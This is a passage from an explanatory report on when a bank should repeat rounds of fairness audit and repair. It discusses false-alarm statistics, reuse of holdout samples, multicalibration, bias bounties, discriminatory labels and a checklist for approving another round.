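In a lending example, the choice between a profit-maximising policy and one based on equal opportunity explained 77% of the variation in long-run fairness, and the profit-maximising policy did better. This is limited support for Liu and colleagues, because fairness was measured by how far the gap in approval rates rose above its starting level. A policy that began with a large gap and kept it would score well. The bank should therefore check the size of the gap in every simulated year as well as the increase. It should also remember that a simulation leaves out any effect its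 designers did not include.

The urn model, *Tier Balancing* and the work on delayed impact rest on theorems and simulations, some with real starting data, and the language-model study is a laboratory experiment. None of the results in this section come from following a deployed system through several rounds of decisions and retraining. Field tests do exist for recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping, music and video sites. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers for bias-reduction methods tested over several rounds of retraining. They kept 24, of which 22 concerned recommender systems, and one of the other two was FairSense.

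The search covered only two main databases and one type of feedback loop, so the true number of relevant studies is probably higher. The 24 it found seem to offer little evidence on discrimination. Fourteen used only simulations. Ten included tests on live users, but only three of those measured fairness, and they seem to look at which items get shown, such as new or less popular ones, rather than how the system treats people of different sexes or races.

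## When repeating audit and repair is justified

Tang and colleagues let their loop restart on newly collected data "if conditions permit", but they don't say what those conditions are. Suppose a bank audits its lending every year and repairs the records whenever it finds a direct effect of 5 points or more. If loan officers keep making decisions the same way, the bank will find the same 20-point effect each year and remove it from the records. It could do this for decades and pass every re-audit without treating applicants any more fairly. Another round is worth running only if the last one improved later decisions, and the bank can find that out only if it sets up the loop properly.

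### Conditions for another round

The bank has to settle on its target and causal graph before the first round. Tang and colleagues say that "clean" data and "fair" predictions are always relative to a definition that the practitioner largely chooses, so a bank that changes the definition between rounds can report progress without any real improvement. For example, reversing the arrow between group and income shrinks the estimated total effect without any change in lending. If the bank has a good reason to revise the graph, such as the discovery of the old credit histories, it should recompute the results of all earlier rounds with the new graph.

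A company should also choose its measure before seeing the results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened with one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of the applications from Black applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants by the standards of US employment law. Earlier research had pooled the vendor's data and found little adverse impact, because disparities in individual positions average out in the total. A company free to choose its measure afterwards could therefore report a success just by switching from analysing each position to pooling them. For the bank, a sensible measure is the direct effect at each income level, along with each group's approval rate so that the bank cannot improve its score by refusing everyone.

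Each round also needs new decisions about real applicants, with the original labels from the officers or the model, because re-auditing the repaired table would mostly test the software. Even new data may not be independent evidence. In the urn model, patrols produced the records that seemed to justify more patrols, so the bank should know how its earlier decisions affected who applied and whose repayments it saw.

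The bank should also decide in advance when to stop and when to undo a change, because otherwise it will tend to stop when it likes the result. If the effect on new decisions has not fallen after an agreed number of rounds, the repair is not addressing the cause, and the bank should change how it lends. The bank can agree to more than one round, since *Tier Balancing* shows that a single round cannot in general achieve that paper's long-term goal. If a change makes things worse for a group, the bank should restore the previous version.

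### False alarms

Even a bank that lends fairly will rarely measure a direct effect of exactly zero, because every audit uses a finite sample. Suppose the bank now lends at the pooled rates, approving 72% of high earners and 28% of low earners in both groups. It audits a fresh sample of 1,000 applications with the same mix of groups and incomes as before. At each income level, the standard error of the difference between the groups is:

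√[0.72 × 0.28 × (1/300 + 1/200)] = 4.1 points

The direct effect averages the two differences with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the shares of high and low earners in group 2. Its standard error is therefore:

√(0.4² + 0.6²) × 4.1 = 3.0 points

If the bank raises an alarm at 5 points in either direction, it will raise a false one in about 9% of rounds. Over ten independent rounds, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%.

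When one of these alarms occurs, the measured effect averages about 6 points, all of it due to chance. A bank that adjusts its lending by that amount creates a real 6-point effect in the opposite direction. Responding to every reading, however small, doesn't solve the problem, because each adjustment builds the latest sampling error into the lending rule. The true effect would then keep varying around zero, typically by about 3 points.

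The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% risk over ten rounds, each round gets 0.5%, which raises the threshold from 5 to 8.3 points. Another option is to keep the threshold at 5 points but act only if a second, fresh sample also shows an effect above 5 points in the same direction.

| Rule | False alarm in one round | At least one in ten rounds | Chance of detecting a true 10-point effect in one round |
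|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 5 points | 9% | 61% | 95% |
| Alarm at 8.3 points | 0.5% | 5% | 72% |
| Alarm at 5 points, confirmed by a second sample | 0.4% | 4% | 91% |

The second sample seems the better choice for the bank, which would need one only after an alarm. The bank could instead keep the 5-point threshold and meet the stricter 0.5% limit with a single sample of about 2,800 applications.

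False alarms are harder to control when the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance. The bank could allow a 2.5% risk of a false alarm in the first round and halve it in each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But by the tenth round, the threshold for a sample of 1,000 would be 12 points, and the audit would miss most effects worth correcting. This is one reason to set a maximum number of rounds.

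Chance can also end a loop too early. If the true effect is 8 points, an audit with a sample of 1,000 will estimate it at less than 5 points about 15% of the time. A bank that changes nothing and repeats the audit until it passes has a 57% chance of passing within five attempts.

### Reusing one audit sample

These calculations assume a fresh sample for every audit. If the bank tests each new version of the repair on the same sample, that sample stops being independent of the repair. The bank uses each result to adjust the repair, and some of the adjustments fit chance features of the sample.

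*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 columns of random numbers and labels assigned by coin toss. Half of the 20,000 records were used for training and half as a holdout set, which is data kept back for checking. A simulated analyst kept only the columns whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier can be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on such labels, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set.

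Their solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst submits a quantity, such as a model's accuracy. If its values on the training and holdout sets differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training value. Otherwise, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. Returning the training value reveals very little about the holdout set, so the analyst can submit an enormous number of quantities as long as few of them have values that differ by more than the threshold. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the analyst from fitting the classifier to the holdout set.

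The formal guarantee is much less practical. For ten checks of a simple average, with a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one discrepancy, the paper's formula requires about 4 million records, whereas ten fresh samples of 2,800 would take 28,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and the looser settings in their experiment worked with far less data. Even so, a bank that receives new applications every year has little reason to reuse an old sample.

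If the bank must reuse a sample, an outsider should hold it and reveal as little as possible. Suppose the outsider tells the bank only whether each repair passes or fails, and the bank fails at most three of the first nine checks. The answers can form 130 different patterns, and each could lead the bank to a different tenth repair. The outsider must allow for all 130 repairs, because any of them might look good by chance. In the worst case, this raises the margin of error on the tenth check from about 6 points to more than 10. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting in a second method, SparseValidate. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) presents a method that also returns only yes-or-no answers, and describes it as suitable for a much more general class of hypotheses than the reusable holdout.

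### Loops that provably end

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) presents a loop of checking and correcting a model's predictions that must eventually end. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 30% chance of some event, the event happens to about 30%. If half of a group would certainly repay a loan and the other half certainly would not, a model that gives everyone in the group a 50% chance is calibrated, but it does not distinguish the reliable borrowers from the rest. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a list, which can be long and include overlapping groups, such as every combination of four attributes.

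The algorithm starts by predicting a 50% chance for everyone. It then searches each listed group for people who share the same current prediction but whose average outcome differs noticeably from that prediction. It changes their predictions to that average and repeats the search until it finds no more such cases.

Repeated audit and repair must end if every fix lowers the average squared error by some minimum amount, because the error cannot fall below zero. Each label is 0 or 1, so if the algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone, the error starts at 0.25. If a fix moves the predictions for a share s of the population by a distance d to the correct average, the error falls by s × d². For example, correcting a 10-point mistake for half of the population lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. If the algorithm accepts only fixes that lower the error by at least 0.005, it can make at most 0.25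 / 0.005 = 50 of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a version of this bound that allows for sampling error and measures the predictions' distance from each person's true probability. To avoid overfitting, their algorithm also accesses its sample only through a mechanism much like Thresholdout.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes opening the search to outsiders. In a bias bounty, an organisation rewards people for finding groups that its model serves badly, as software companies reward people for finding security flaws. In this version, a participant must submit both a rule that identifies the group and a model that predicts better for it. This excludes groups for which nobody can improve the predictions, such as blurry photographs in face recognition. The organisation accepts a submission if the group's share of the population,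 multiplied by the reduction in the group's error rate, reaches a threshold. It then uses the new model for that group and the old one for everyone else. Each accepted submission lowers the overall error by at least the threshold, and error cannot fall below zero, so only a limited number can be accepted.

A later fix can undo an earlier one because groups overlap. A new model for women might make worse predictions for older people, whom a previous fix had helped. The framework therefore compares the current model's results for each accepted group with those of every earlier version. If an earlier version was clearly better for a group, the framework restores that version for the group's members. These restorations count towards the same limit, so they cannot keep the loop running indefinitely.

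The protection covers only groups that have already had an accepted fix. In an experiment on income data from Oregon, fixes for young and middle-aged people significantly raised the error for a category of Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, for whom nobody had yet proposed a fix. A bank can avoid this by listing the groups it wants to protect before it starts and checking all of them after every change.

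Globus-Harris and colleagues also tried the framework with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams made 15 accepted updates and reduced the model's error rate from 28.0% to 16.7%. The first two updates, separate models for men and women, reduced it to 17.0%. The other 13, for groups such as general office clerks and estate agents, reduced it by only another 0.3 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.005, the loop would have stopped after two updates and kept almost all of the benefit. Some of the later gains may not be real, because the organisers had switched off the protection against overfitting to the holdout set. For full protection over 100 submissions at that threshold and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a requirement of about 4 billion records.

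### When the recorded labels are discriminatory

Both guarantees measure error against the recorded labels. If the bank runs the multicalibration algorithm on the original loan table, listing the two groups and the two income levels, it makes six fixes:

| People | Prediction before | Prediction after | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 64% | 0.0098 |
| Group 2 | 50% | 36% | 0.0098 |
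| Group 1, high income | 64% | 80% | 0.0077 |
| Group 1, low income | 64% | 40% | 0.0115 |
| Group 2, high income | 36% | 60% | 0.0115 |
| Group 2, low income | 36% | 20% | 0.0077 |

The error falls from 0.25 to 0.192, after which no mistakes remain to correct. Each step corrected a mistake about the officers' past decisions, so the final predictions exactly match the bank's original approval rates and reproduce the officers' discrimination, including the 20-point direct effect.

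The procedure would even reverse a good repair. Suppose the bank starts with a levelled-up model, which approves 80% of high earners and 40% of low earners in both groups, but keeps the old decisions as labels. Lowering the predictions for group 2's high earners to 60% reduces the error by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. Lowering the predictions for group 2's low earners to 20% reduces the error by 0.012. Both reductions exceed the threshold of 0.005, so the algorithm would accept both changes and restore the discrimination.

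Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address discrimination that arises when an algorithm learns from data, and they name "unfair" data as the most important issue that multicalibration leaves out. Globus-Harris and colleagues say that their framework cannot correct biases that come from collecting the wrong dataset. It can still show where better data are needed, since a group whose error stays high despite many attempts to reduce it probably needs better records. But this would not help with the loan table, where a model can reproduce the discriminatory approval rates without error.

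A model should reproduce the labels when they record the relevant event accurately for everyone. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and an accurate model should reflect that. The bank's approvals differ because they record the conduct in question.

### Outside standards for the labels

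To avoid converging on its own past decisions, the bank needs some evidence about the correct labels that those decisions did not produce.

Blind re-review suits decision labels best. In each round, reviewers who cannot see applicants' group or district make fresh decisions on a random sample of new applications, and the bank compares their approval rates with its own. With 100 files from each combination of group and income, the margin of error on each rate is about 8 points when the reviewers approve 80%. That sample is large enough to detect the original 20-point difference among group 2's high earners, but not a small one. The reviewers' standards may change over the years, which could look like a change in the bank's lending. Including some files from earlier rounds would reveal whether the standards had changed.

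The bank can get evidence about repayment from the trial loans suggested earlier, made to a random sample of people it would otherwise refuse. If borrowers from group 2 repay more often than borrowers from group 1 with the same income, the bank has probably held group 2 to a stricter standard. With 100 trial loans in each group and repayment rates of around 70%, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, so the bank may have to combine several rounds. Using the earlier figures of $100 earned on a repaid loan and $400 lost on a default, the bank would lose $15,000 on 100 trial loans if half of them defaulted. Defaults hurt the borrowers too, so the bank should keep these loans small.

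Waiting for the outcomes of ordinary loans is cheaper, but those records have the gaps and distortions described earlier. The outcome being measured can also be the wrong one. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a US algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future healthcare costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. According to a study the paper cites, a closer measure of medical need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Repeatedly checking the algorithm against actual costs would have improved its cost predictions without fixing this problem.

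No single standard is enough to check the corrected labels. Repayment shows whether a loan was a good risk, but a bank can discriminate between two people who would both repay. Re-reviewing the applications tests the officers' judgement more directly, though it relies on the judgement of other people. If the two standards agree, the bank has a much better reason to trust its corrected labels.

### Repeated audits in practice

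No organisation seems to have published the results of several rounds of audit and repair on its own decisions. The closest evidence comes from repeated audits without repairs. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested language models from five providers in the role of investors, deciding whether to fund start-ups and how much to invest. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The audit ran three times over 13 months, with 248,400 queries in total. After a year, the same model under the same name showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Models that replaced retired ones had the same bias as their predecessors, but its size and form had changed significantly.

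A bank that rents its model from such a provider could therefore see the direct effect fall after a repair and credit the repair, when the fall was due to the provider changing the model. Facchini found that providers give between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements, and recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. The bank could also keep running the unrepaired version on a test set alongside the repaired one. If the unrepaired version's results also change, something other than the repair is affecting them.

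*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports concerns that companies running their own bounties have a potential conflict of interest and lack incentives to use what participants find. The same concerns apply to a bank that audits its own repairs, which is a good reason to have an outsider hold the audit sample and to agree in advance what the bank must do with the result.

### A checklist for approving another round

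The bank should go ahead only if it can answer yes to all of these questions:

- **Target:** Are the graph, the admissible attributes and the measure the same as in the first round, or has the bank recomputed the earlier results with the new ones?
- **Data:** Does the round use new, unrepaired decisions, with a record of which officers or model version made them?
- **Audit sample:** Does someone outside the repair team hold a sample that the repair has not used?
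- **Size of the effect:** Is the effect large enough to be worth correcting, and has a second sample confirmed it?
- **Labels:** Does evidence from outside the bank's past decisions support the corrected labels?
- **Progress:** After earlier repairs, did the effect on new decisions fall within the agreed number of rounds, without making any listed group worse off? If not, the bank should change how it lends.
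- **Ending:** Has the bank set a maximum number of rounds, and does it know which result would make it undo the change?
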